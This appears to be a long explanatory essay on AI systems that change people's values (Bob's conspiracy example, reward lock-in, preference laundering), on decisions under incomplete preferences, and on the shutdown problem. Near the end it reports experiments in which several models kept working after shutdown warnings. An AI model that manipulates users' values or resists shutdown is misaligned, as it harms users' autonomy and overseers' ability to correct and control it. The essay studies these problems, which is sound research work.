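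In their main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob's standards require the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he has become a believer, while influenced Bob's standards require it always to show them.

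Now suppose the system judges each step by Bob's values at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing conspiracies at every step costs 100 at first, while Bob is still in his natural state, and then earns 100 at each of the remaining steps:

$$-100+100(H-1)=100H-200$$

With one step, influence yields −100 and inaction yields 10. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20. With three, they are 100 and 30, and influence has the higher total from then on. Recommender systems trained on clicks have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

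Carroll and colleagues argue that defending real-time reward by saying the numbers show Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that his two selves use the same scale. Natural Bob could try to prevent the change by reporting a penalty of −10,000 instead of −100, but influenced Bob could then report a larger reward, and so on indefinitely.

They also give a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against the preferences of both selves. In the original state, inaction is worth 5 and influence 0. In the influenced state, inaction is worth 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, yet over ten steps the best plan influences the person nine times and earns 185, while constant inaction earns 50. The plan earns more because the influenced self scores both actions 20 points higher. If the scores measure happiness on a scale that both selves really share, making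 the person happier may be worth it. But if they only represent preferences, the 20-point difference is meaningless, because the zero of such a scale is arbitrary.

A modeller who includes θ in the state and uses one reward function must still decide which of a person's cognitive states should be the basis for judging each event.

### Eight answers to whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could follow. They illustrate several of the objectives' failures with Derek, a character they adapt from Parfit's poet. Derek wants to be a poet even if it would make him unhappy. He does nothing about it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and he hates being a poet once he becomes one.

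| Objective | Whose values judge each step | What it gets right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | It can pay to turn people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It can pay to make the final self easy to please |
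| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | Changing the person doesn't change the standard | It can lock in early values, or make the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would probably have had at that step without the system | It allows for ordinary growth | It gives no credit for growth beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at that step, but the plan may not alter how those values develop | It rules out influence | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
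| Myopic reward | The person's values at that step, with no planning beyond it | Nothing is gained by preparing later approval | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less useful |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set of values throughout | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice, and the best plan may lead the person away from those values |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set of values, each applied to the whole plan | No version of the person finds the plan worse than inaction | It often permits only inaction |

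The examples prove that each failure can happen, not that it is common. They are all small, invented problems in which the system knows exactly how people will change.

### Initial values and lock-in

A system that judges every future by a person's initial values can't improve its score by changing the standard, but it may try to stop the person's values from changing. Judging by initial values works for Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, its best plan is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he changed his mind, the system would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, after the idea of value lock-in, in which advanced AI keeps a whole society's values from changing.

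Lock-in can also involve keeping people away from experiences that might change their values. In a hypothetical cooking game, a human player likes delivering finished dishes and has no interest in handling onions. Doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, so delivering one onion would shift half of their preference from dishes to onions. A robot that judges by the player's initial values has a reason to stop them from picking up an onion, even when doing so would improve the team's score.

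Updating the system's record of what the person wants may not help, because someone whose values the system has locked in will report those same values again. The problem also applies to societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems tied to people's historical preferences will fit less and less well as norms change.

Serving someone's initial values can require changing them. The assistant urges Derek into poetry to satisfy his ambition and keeps him there, although he now scores his life at −10 per step. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. The system makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but by his new standard he is doing worse than before.

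### Final values and manipulation

Judging by final values avoids lock-in and respects the idea that people learn from experience. But it gives no weight to objections from earlier selves, so influencing someone can score highest even over a single step. In that case, showing Bob conspiracies scores 100, because his values afterwards determine the score, while doing nothing scores 10. Real-time reward, by contrast, counts natural Bob's −100 for the first step.

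Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with ordinary training on human feedback, which can reward flattery as well as correct answers. Simulated hindsight helps when the outcome doesn't change people's standards, as in the shopping experiments, but someone who lives beside a reservoir for twenty years may come to want something different from a valley.

A company may also have its own reasons to change what its customers want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually moves users towards wishes that are commercially or politically useful, and then appears to serve those users by granting the wishes.

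### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, compares each plan with inaction. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of plan π as judged throughout by cognitive state θ. A plan is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the plan of always doing nothing. From the plans that pass, the system picks one that no other passing plan dominates. Like the earlier test for dominance, the rule needs no common scale.

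The test does permit some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either choice. Future cook Taylor and future teacher Taylor disagree about which career is better, but they and present Taylor all prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either one. For Bob, showing him any of the conspiracies lowers the total by 110 points according to his natural state, so only inaction passes the test.

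Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that the rule is so cautious that it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They attribute this to inaction always passing the test. That can't be the whole explanation, since the rule rejects inaction when a passing plan dominates it, as in Taylor's case. The real obstacle is the number of selves that can veto a plan. Suppose each reachable self has a 90 per cent chance of judging a plan at least as good as inaction, and their judgements are independent. With ten selves, the plan passes about 35 per cent of the time, and with fifty, about 0.5 per cent. Real selves agree more often than that, but an influential system can produce many more than fifty of them.

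Some of those vetoes are hard to justify, because the reachable selves include ones that the chosen plan would never bring about. For example, if a piano-teaching program could make a pupil hate music by teaching badly, then the version of the pupil who hates music gets a veto over good lessons.

In the valley, the test gives a more useful answer. Suppose residents would delay without the system and end up with late small works. The dam fails because residents after a restoration would score it 24, below the 39 they give to late small works. The wetland fails because residents after a dam would score it 15. Leaving lotteries aside, small works is the only new plan that passes. It dominates late small works, so it would pass whatever non-negative weights people came to give the three values. But if residents would have built the small works promptly on their own, that becomes the baseline,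 and the system can't improve on doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline of "doing nothing" is hard to define for many systems. A recommender, for example, has to show its users something, and even listing items by date influences what they see.

### Short and long horizons

If influence requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit, a planner with a short horizon may not look far enough ahead to count the benefit. In Bob's case, a horizon of two steps is short enough to prevent the influence. A short horizon can also make some influence impossible, since a system that plans only five steps ahead can't plan a campaign that takes ten.

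Longer horizons make influence worthwhile even when the gain per step is small. If influenced Bob gave each conspiracy 20 points instead of 100, influencing him would yield more total reward from a horizon of 13 steps onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two sets of values, an irreversible change between them, and actions whose results are certain. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

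However, short horizons don't make a system safe. A system that looks one step ahead is the most likely to promote clickbait, which earns an immediate click but then leaves the user disillusioned with the site. A longer horizon takes that disillusionment into account, which was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead, but it could also reward a system for getting users addicted.

Some influence earns more reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. Suppose doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influencing someone loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero. Influence is the better plan only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested the system only at 5 and 16 steps would miss the incentive to influence.

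It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank the options by how long the user's whole session is likely to last. If its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans the entire session.

### Growth or manipulation?

Most people want to prevent some changes to their values and welcome others. Some apparent changes cause little difficulty because the person is only discovering what they wanted all along, and a system can aim at those informed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this approach leaves out genuine changes of value, whether they come from drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience.

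Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics of their model may be unable to distinguish good changes from bad ones. In one example, Diana is tired and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudges, but exercise gives her energy, and energetic Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The actions, transitions and rewards are identical to Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and 100 for each later one. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would object to a system that converted Bob. Any rule that uses only the model's structure must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong.

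One reply is that the model leaves out the relevant difference, which is that only Bob's new values depend on falsehoods. Recording the accuracy of Bob's and Diana's beliefs would make the cases formally different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice, particularly for systems such as social media feeds that influence hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. Their argument therefore shows that someone has to decide which facts about a change make it acceptable, but it doesn't rule out a formal test.

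One candidate is people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) stress the importance of these in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. If tired Diana wishes she enjoyed exercise, that supports the nudge. But influenced Bob may be delighted that he now sees through the official story, so the planner still has to decide which self's meta-preferences to follow.

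Kanwal and Tran propose constraints on how a system may change people. One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when looking back on the course of events from the end. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as judging by final values, because Bob, once influenced, endorses what happened to him.

Another constraint limits the size and speed of change. At each step, it measures the distance between the person's average preferences under the system's plan π and under a baseline plan $\pi_0$:

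$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The total influence over all steps must stay within a budget, and no single step may exceed a maximum. These limits treat Bob and Diana alike if their preferences move equally far. Averaging also hides some large changes. A system that was equally likely to push a person to either political extreme could leave the average unchanged, and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the whole probability distribution of preferences, as Carroll and colleagues do when they define influence, would detect the change.

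Epistemic integrity is the constraint that best separates the two cases. It forbids a system from acting in ways expected to make someone's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences, so it blocks the conspiracies and allows the nudges. But it misses manipulation that doesn't depend on false beliefs, such as frightening people with true stories or flattering them into agreement. In the valley, newcomers who value the reservoir above the lost meadows may have every fact right. Kanwal and Tran accept that their constraints rest on moral commitments, and that a limit on influence could be wrong where someone's existing values come from addiction or discrimination.

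The cause of a change in values also matters for training. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral judgements shift over time, notes that the right technical response depends on why they shift. A system could give more weight to someone's recent answers if their views have matured, but it should treat the variation as noise if the answers only fluctuate.

### What happens when people use language models

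The largest recent study of these effects in ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is an observational analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. A tool summarised the conversations without showing them to the researchers, who looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In one of their illustrations, which resembles the valley, someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest knows the forest is ecologically important, but is pressured during a conversation with an AI assistant, without noticing, into believing that economic needs should come first.

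Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher for personal topics such as relationships. Some users sent messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risk a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could reward the kind of influence that the final-values objective permits. In a separate test on artificial prompts, even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the riskier response.

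This evidence is limited because Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user valued before or did afterwards. Ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and some people may like to defer. The share of risky conversations in the feedback data seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

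Kanwal and Tran cite two randomised experiments on an older technology, Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, changing the posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed. In the other, conducted before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result shows how a conversation with a language model affects someone's values.

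Experiments on that question would have to separate changes in people's values from changes in how they report them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed only the reports. Participants compared short routes of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. A route can be judged by the points it collected or by whether each move was the best available. The researchers tried showing participants the calculated scores, training them to use one standard, and rewording the question. Each method significantly shifted answers towards at least one intended standard, although the game's rewards stayed the same.

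A user who answers questions about their values differently after a month with an AI assistant may only have learned a new way of answering. To show that the assistant changed users' values, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to use it and others not to, compare the two groups' answers, and ask again later in different words.

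## Choosing step by step without a full ranking

The ParetoUD test lets a system act only if no possible version of a person would find the plan worse than inaction. A cautious system could similarly rank one plan above another only when all of the valley's value structures agree. This is the dominance test used earlier to remove plans, but here the system has no other way to rank them. The test ranks only one of the six pairs of plans in the valley, and an agent that makes several choices in a row can end up worse off because the other five pairs are unranked.

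Suppose the system has approved small works, and the district offers to build the dam instead. The ranking gives no reason to refuse, so the system may accept. After several years of surveys, the district offers to carry out the small works after all, and again the ranking gives no reason to refuse.

| Exchange | Better for | Worse for | Does the system have a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small works for the dam | Prosperity (45 to 100) | Nature (45 to 0), community (45 to 40) | No |
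| The dam for late small works | Nature (0 to 40) | Prosperity (100 to 40), community (40 to 30) | No |
| Both exchanges together | Nothing | Prosperity (45 to 40), nature (45 to 40), community (45 to 30) | Yes, late small works is worse |

The system ends with a plan that is worse on every value than the one it started with. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it has no ranking, this happens a quarter of the time.

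The system here could have refused either exchange, so its preferences didn't force it into a loss, unlike the agent's in the money pump described earlier. Sami Petersen's 2023 article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this a non-forcing money pump and argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid both forcing and non-forcing money pumps.

### Having no preference is not indifference

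The system doesn't rank the dam against small works, which is different from being indifferent between them. If the two plans were exactly equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better plan. Suppose engineers improve small works by one point in every column, to 46, 46 and 46. The improved plan is better than the old one, but it still isn't ranked against the dam, which remains far ahead on prosperity. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

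In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. We can't represent these preferences by giving each flavour a number, where a higher number means a flavour is preferred and equal numbers mean no preference. Pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, but the two mints need different numbers.

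Joseph Raz proposed the test in 1986 as the mark of what he called incommensurability. *Value Incommensurability*, by Andersson and Herlitz, describes three explanations of such cases. Raz held that the options can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang and Wlodek Rabinowicz think they can be compared, but stand in some relation other than better, worse or equal. John Broome thinks it is indeterminate which of those three relations holds. On any of these accounts, finding out more about the options wouldn't settle the matter. But Blume and colleagues mention gaps that only reflect a lack of time to think, which more thought could fill.

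The gaps in the ranking are between particular plans, not between prosperity and nature as such. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes this distinction. In the valley, the three values have no common scale, but the system can still rank small works above late small works. A large enough improvement can also close a gap. For example, if small works scored 100 for prosperity and kept its other scores, it would dominate the dam.

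### Avoiding the loss

The most direct response is to complete the ranking. With the original credences as weights, the dam scores 53, small works 45 and late small works 38, so the system accepts the dam and then refuses late small works. Minimax regret also gives a complete ranking of the listed plans, but under that rule the system keeps small works and refuses the dam. Either ranking prevents the loss, but choosing between them means settling the dispute about values that left the ranking incomplete. Both rules also need the common scale that the system lacked.

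The system could instead predict its own later choices, which is called sophisticated choice. An agent using this method usually works backwards, predicting what it would do at the last decision and then deciding what to do before that. But if the system accepts the dam, it will have no preference between keeping the dam and taking late small works, so it has no basis for a prediction. If it expects to choose by tossing a coin, accepting the dam leads to average scores of 70, 20 and 35, which the system doesn't rank against small works either. It may therefore accept the dam and, depending on the toss, end up with late small works.

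In 1995, Rabinowicz proposed a fix: solve the problem separately for each way the later choice could go. If the system assumes it will keep the dam, both the dam and small works are acceptable. If it assumes it will take late small works, only small works is acceptable. It then compares the acceptable options, picks small works or the dam, and follows that plan unless it has a positive reason to deviate. This prevents the loss in the valley. But Petersen shows that the method can still lead to a dominated result for a broader class of preferences that need not be transitive.

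Under Edward McClennen's resolute choice (1990), an agent adopts a complete plan and keeps to it. At the start, the system can plan to keep small works, to switch to the dam and stay there, or to make both exchanges. The last plan is dominated, so the system adopts one of the other two. If it adopts the dam plan, it refuses late small works when the offer comes.

Critics such as Johan Gustafsson object that a rational agent's preferences shouldn't depend on the past. Two systems could face the same choice in the same valley, between the dam and late small works, yet one would have to refuse late small works only because it had once given up something better. Thornley replies that someone building an AI system doesn't need to settle whether this is irrational, because it is enough that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. A more practical weakness is that the plan may have no instruction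 for the later offer if the system didn't anticipate that someone would propose small works again.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, handles surprises better. At each decision, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and avoids any that are worse than a plan it could have had earlier. When the district offers late small works, the system remembers that it gave up small works, which is better than the late version by every value, so it keeps the dam. The rule only chooses among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent act against a preference. If the dam proved impossible and only late small works remained, the system could still accept that plan.

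The agent needs a record of the options it has given up, and some of the proofs assume that its preferences stay the same. If the dam changes what the valley's residents want, a plan that was worse than small works by their old values might no longer be worse.

A simpler rule would also have prevented the loss. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes having no preference between two options as being unwilling to trade either for the other. A system following this rule would have kept small works when the district offered the dam. But as Thornley points out, some choices have no obvious status quo. The rule also makes the result depend on where the system starts, since a system that had first approved the dam would not exchange it for small works.

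### Which plans are permissible?

An agent with an incomplete ranking needs a rule for what it may choose. Maximality permits a plan if no available rival is better by every value structure. E-admissibility, a stricter rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits a plan only if it is best by at least one. Leaving aside ties, the two rules contain the same comparison in a different order:

$$\text{Maximality: for every rival }\pi'\text{ there is some }i\text{ with }V_i(\pi)\ge V_i(\pi')$$

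$$\text{E-admissibility: there is some }i\text{ with }V_i(\pi)\ge V_i(\pi')\text{ for every rival }\pi'$$

Under maximality, a plan can be permissible because it is better than different rivals on different values. Small works is permissible because it is better than the dam for nature and better than the wetland for prosperity. E-admissibility requires a single value structure that ranks the plan above all its rivals. No value structure does that for small works, so only the dam and the wetland are permissible under E-admissibility.

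Levi's rule is often applied to every weighted mixture of the standards as well as to the standards themselves. A plan scoring 70, 70 and 45 would then be permissible, because it is best when prosperity and nature each get half the weight. Small works would still be impermissible, because no set of weights makes it best.

E-admissibility ensures that a planner can always defend its choice by a single consistent standard, but it can rule out a compromise that does tolerably well by every standard. It also doesn't prevent the loss from the two exchanges. If the system judges each exchange as a separate choice between two plans, each offers a plan that is best by at least one value, so the system may accept both.

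An observer could easily misread an agent that follows either rule. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that people with consistent but incomplete preferences can appear to choose in circles when forced to choose. For example, the agent might choose the dam over small works, late small works over the dam, and small works over late small works, even though only the last choice reflects a preference.

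The same work mentions supermajority rules, which settle more comparisons than unanimity does but not all of them. Suppose the system ranks one plan above another when value structures with at least 60 per cent of the credence agree. Prosperity and community continuity both favour the dam over late small works, and their combined credence is 65 per cent, so the system would now refuse to exchange the dam for late small works. But it could still go from small works to the wetland and from the wetland to late small works, because neither exchange has 60 per cent of the credence for or against it.

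### Solving a decision tree from its end

Backward induction, the method behind dynamic programming, solves the last decision first, then moves backwards one step at a time. It works for an agent that maximises one expected score. Huntley and Troffaes study backward induction under other decision rules in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011).

Their central condition is subtree perfectness, which means that the options that are optimal at a later decision shouldn't depend on the larger decision tree around it. In their example, someone can take scones now, or decline them and then choose between cake and ice cream. If the person plans to decline the scones and have ice cream, they should also choose ice cream if scones were never offered and the only options were cake and ice cream.

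Maximality fails this condition in the valley. Applied to the whole tree, it permits the system to keep small works or to switch to the dam and stay there, but never to take late small works. Applied only to the later choice between the dam and late small works, it permits both. Huntley and Troffaes prove that subtree perfectness requires a complete and transitive ranking of the options, along with other conditions.

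Backward induction can still work without subtree perfectness. At the last decision, the planner keeps both the dam and late small works, because neither is worse than the other. It then moves back a step, adds small works and removes late small works. This leaves small works and the dam, the same answer as considering the whole tree at once. Huntley and Troffaes show that, in general, subtree perfectness is enough for backward induction to work but isn't necessary.

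The method can go wrong when, at a later decision, the rule favours an option that contributes poorly to the overall plan. Suppose the next decade in the valley is equally likely to be dry or wet, and a planner judges each plan by its average prosperity score or its average nature score, whichever is lower.

| Choice | Prosperity | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a fixed agreement now | 48 | 48 |
| Wait. If dry: irrigate | 100 | 0 |
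| Wait. If dry: compromise | 45 | 45 |
| Wait. If wet: flood the meadows | 0 | 100 |
| Wait. If wet: compromise | 45 | 45 |

Once the weather is known, the planner would choose the compromise in either case, since its lower score is 45 instead of 0. Working backwards, it values waiting at 45 and signs the agreement. But a plan to irrigate if it is dry and flood the meadows if it is wet averages 50 for both values, which is better than the agreement. The planner rejects this plan because it predicts that it wouldn't follow the plan once the weather is known.

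Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, constructs a case where the chosen plan is worse whatever happens. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the odds for red. With small payments added to his example, an agent has two options:

- Go up and toss a coin. After heads, it can bet $100 on red, or bet $100 on black and receive an extra $2 whatever the result. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.
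- Go down and receive $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow.

An agent that strongly dislikes unknown odds would bet on red after either toss, so it values going up at $33.33. Going down has a one in three chance of the $100, however many balls are black, so the agent values it at $34.33 and goes down. But going up and then betting on black after heads and yellow after tails would pay exactly $1 more than going down in every possible case.

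Resolute choice prevents this, because the agent can adopt the better plan and stick to it. Computing that plan is hard because comparing every complete plan soon becomes impractical. Jaffray first considers a light commitment, in which the agent takes only steps that belong to some undominated plan. This protects it from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. But steps taken from different undominated plans can still combine into a dominated one.

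In his stronger procedure, the planner chooses several sets of positive weights for the possible events and uses ordinary dynamic programming to find the best plan for each set. All of these plans are undominated. The planner then works backwards through these plans, choosing among them with the agent's real rule, but it keeps each partial plan attached to an undominated plan for the rest of the tree.

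The weights in this procedure apply to events, such as which ball comes out of the urn. A planner could put weights on the value structures instead, but it would then find only two plans for the valley, the dam and the wetland. This would keep the system from ending up with late small works, but it would also rule out the compromise.

### A lottery that is better only on average

Lotteries create a further problem for incomplete preferences. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) imagines someone who likes apples and oranges but has no fixed exchange rate between them. They have no preference for or against gaining four apples and losing two oranges, written (4, −2), or the reverse, (−2, 4). A fair coin toss between the two trades would gain them one apple and one orange on average. Should they prefer the toss to keeping what they have?

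If they judge by averages, they should, because one more of each fruit is clearly better. But they will get one of the trades, not the average, and they don't prefer either trade to what they have. Lederman turns this thought into an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The system violates this axiom if it prefers the earlier coin toss between the dam and the wetland to small works because of the toss's average scores.

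Someone might accept Negative Dominance and simply stop averaging across different goods. Lederman proves that this isn't enough. The conflict returns if the agent averages only when a single good varies and also accepts Independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better. The argument has four steps:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
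2. By Independence, a lottery with equal chances of all four results is also as good as no change.
3. Add four oranges to the result that loses four apples, and four apples to the result that loses four oranges. The lottery is now better than no change. Its four results are (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 4) and (4, −4).
4. Group the results in pairs. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), because only the apples vary. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2), because only the oranges vary. The whole lottery is therefore as good as the original coin toss.

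The agent must then prefer the coin toss to no change, although it prefers neither of its possible outcomes to no change. Lederman shows that the conflict remains when the agent accepts some trade-offs between the goods, and when it dislikes risk within each good.

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, gives up Independence and proves that a theory of this kind is consistent. One reason to give up Independence is that an average doesn't show whether gains occur together. A coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average as the toss between the trades, but it offers a chance of something plainly better than no change. The drawback is that Independence is part of the standard case for expected utility, and many planning methods rely on it.

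Comparing two lotteries only outcome by outcome can miss a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose a coin decides which of two envelopes contains the dam and which contains small works, and someone then slightly improves whichever plan is in the right-hand envelope. However the coin lands, the plans in the two envelopes are unranked. Yet each envelope is equally likely to contain either plan, and the right-hand one always contains an improved version. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that a rational agent must prefer the right-hand envelope. Negative Dominance allows this preference because the improved dam, a possible outcome of the right-hand envelope, is better than the ordinary dam, a possible outcome of the left-hand one.

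### Incomplete preferences in AI systems

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for incomplete preferences in AI by studying assistance games. In these games, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but can learn them only from the person's choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off. Earlier work on these games found that a robot has less reason to defer if it is confident about what the person wants and believes the person often makes mistakes.

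Training on human feedback usually requires people to pick one of two answers, even if they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to an AI assistant, because they may choose differently on different occasions. A resident of the valley might pick the dam on Monday and small works on Friday. An assistant that assumes complete preferences would treat one of those answers as a mistake, and might trust its own judgement over the resident's. If the resident could say that the plans are incomparable, the assistant would not have this false evidence of error.

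Thornley makes a different argument, about agents that might resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either to be shut down sooner or to run for longer. It could be neutral only if it were exactly indifferent between the two, and a small improvement to either option would then create a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after such an improvement. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time.

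In his example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but is more likely to run for longer.

| Length of life | Allow: probability | Allow: paperclips | Resist: probability | Resist: paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two steps | 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it 1.8 paperclips on average, while allowing shutdown gives it 1.2. Thornley's agent instead compares the two actions at each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, and the agent won't give up paperclips to make one length more likely than the other. Similarly, someone with no preference among the flavours on an ice cream wheel wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the spin. So the agent allows shutdown even though its goal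 is worthless to people.

The guarantee applies only when resisting leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Thornley and his co-authors trained simple reinforcement-learning agents to choose randomly between lives of different lengths by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. He reports that this worked well, but those agents were far simpler than a system that could plan its own escape.

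One objection is that incomplete preferences wouldn't last. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* claims that they "want to complete". An agent that notices it could end up worse off through a series of exchanges between options it doesn't rank has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Resolute choice and Petersen's rule weaken that reason because they prevent the losses without filling the gaps.

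They may do so by making the agent act as if its ranking were complete, a worry Petersen calls trammelling. Once the system has given up small works, for example, it will always choose the dam over late small works. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. He proves that when agents face options they never imagined, some sets of options always remain unranked.

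A reader's comment on the article objects that this only moves the trammelling to the first step. The objection is serious for shutdown, because an arbitrary early commitment to staying on could be as dangerous as a preference for staying on. Thornley's proposal partly answers it. A competent agent never assigns zero probability to any length of life, so it chooses between lotteries that all include the same lengths, rather than picking one length at random and then defending it. Among those lotteries, it consistently allows shutdown when resisting would use up resources.

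Another concern is usefulness. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. For instance, an agent that won't spend resources to change how long it runs might decline to buy a backup power supply that its users would want.

Whether such a tax is worthwhile depends partly on how strongly AI systems resist shutdown without it. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working on maths problems after a shutdown warning in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes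 that these results don't show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They also don't show that instructions would be enough, since shutdown would only have stopped the models from finishing a list of maths problems. Thornley offers his proposal as a third line of defence, for agents that turn out not to share human goals and not to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

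## Waiting and keeping options open

A planner that is uncertain about values can also put off the decision until it has more information. Waiting matters most when a choice is irreversible. A crew can remove low embankments if they turn out to be a mistake, but if the system floods the valley, draining the reservoir won't bring back the old meadows or the families who left.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed irreversible projects with uncertain environmental costs. Whoever builds now gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. The value of keeping that chance, which economists call quasi-option value, strengthens the case for postponing the project.

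### What waiting is worth in the valley

Suppose the valley's three columns share a scale, nothing gets worse during the wait, and the system learns for certain which value structure is right by the end of it. There is a 0.45 probability that prosperity is right, in which case the system builds the dam and scores 100. There is a 0.35 probability that nature is right and a 0.20 probability that community continuity is right. The system chooses the wetland in both cases, scoring 100 for nature and 50 for community continuity. The expected score with waiting is therefore 45 + 35 + 10 = 90. The best choice now is the dam, with a credence-weighted score of 53, so waiting is worth up to 37 points.

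In general, if e is the evidence that arrives and $C_i(e)$ is the credence in value structure i after seeing it, the gain before any cost of delay is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_\pi\sum_i C_i(e)\,V_i(\pi)\Big]-\max_\pi\sum_i C_i\,V_i(\pi)$$

This can't be negative, because the planner can always ignore the evidence.

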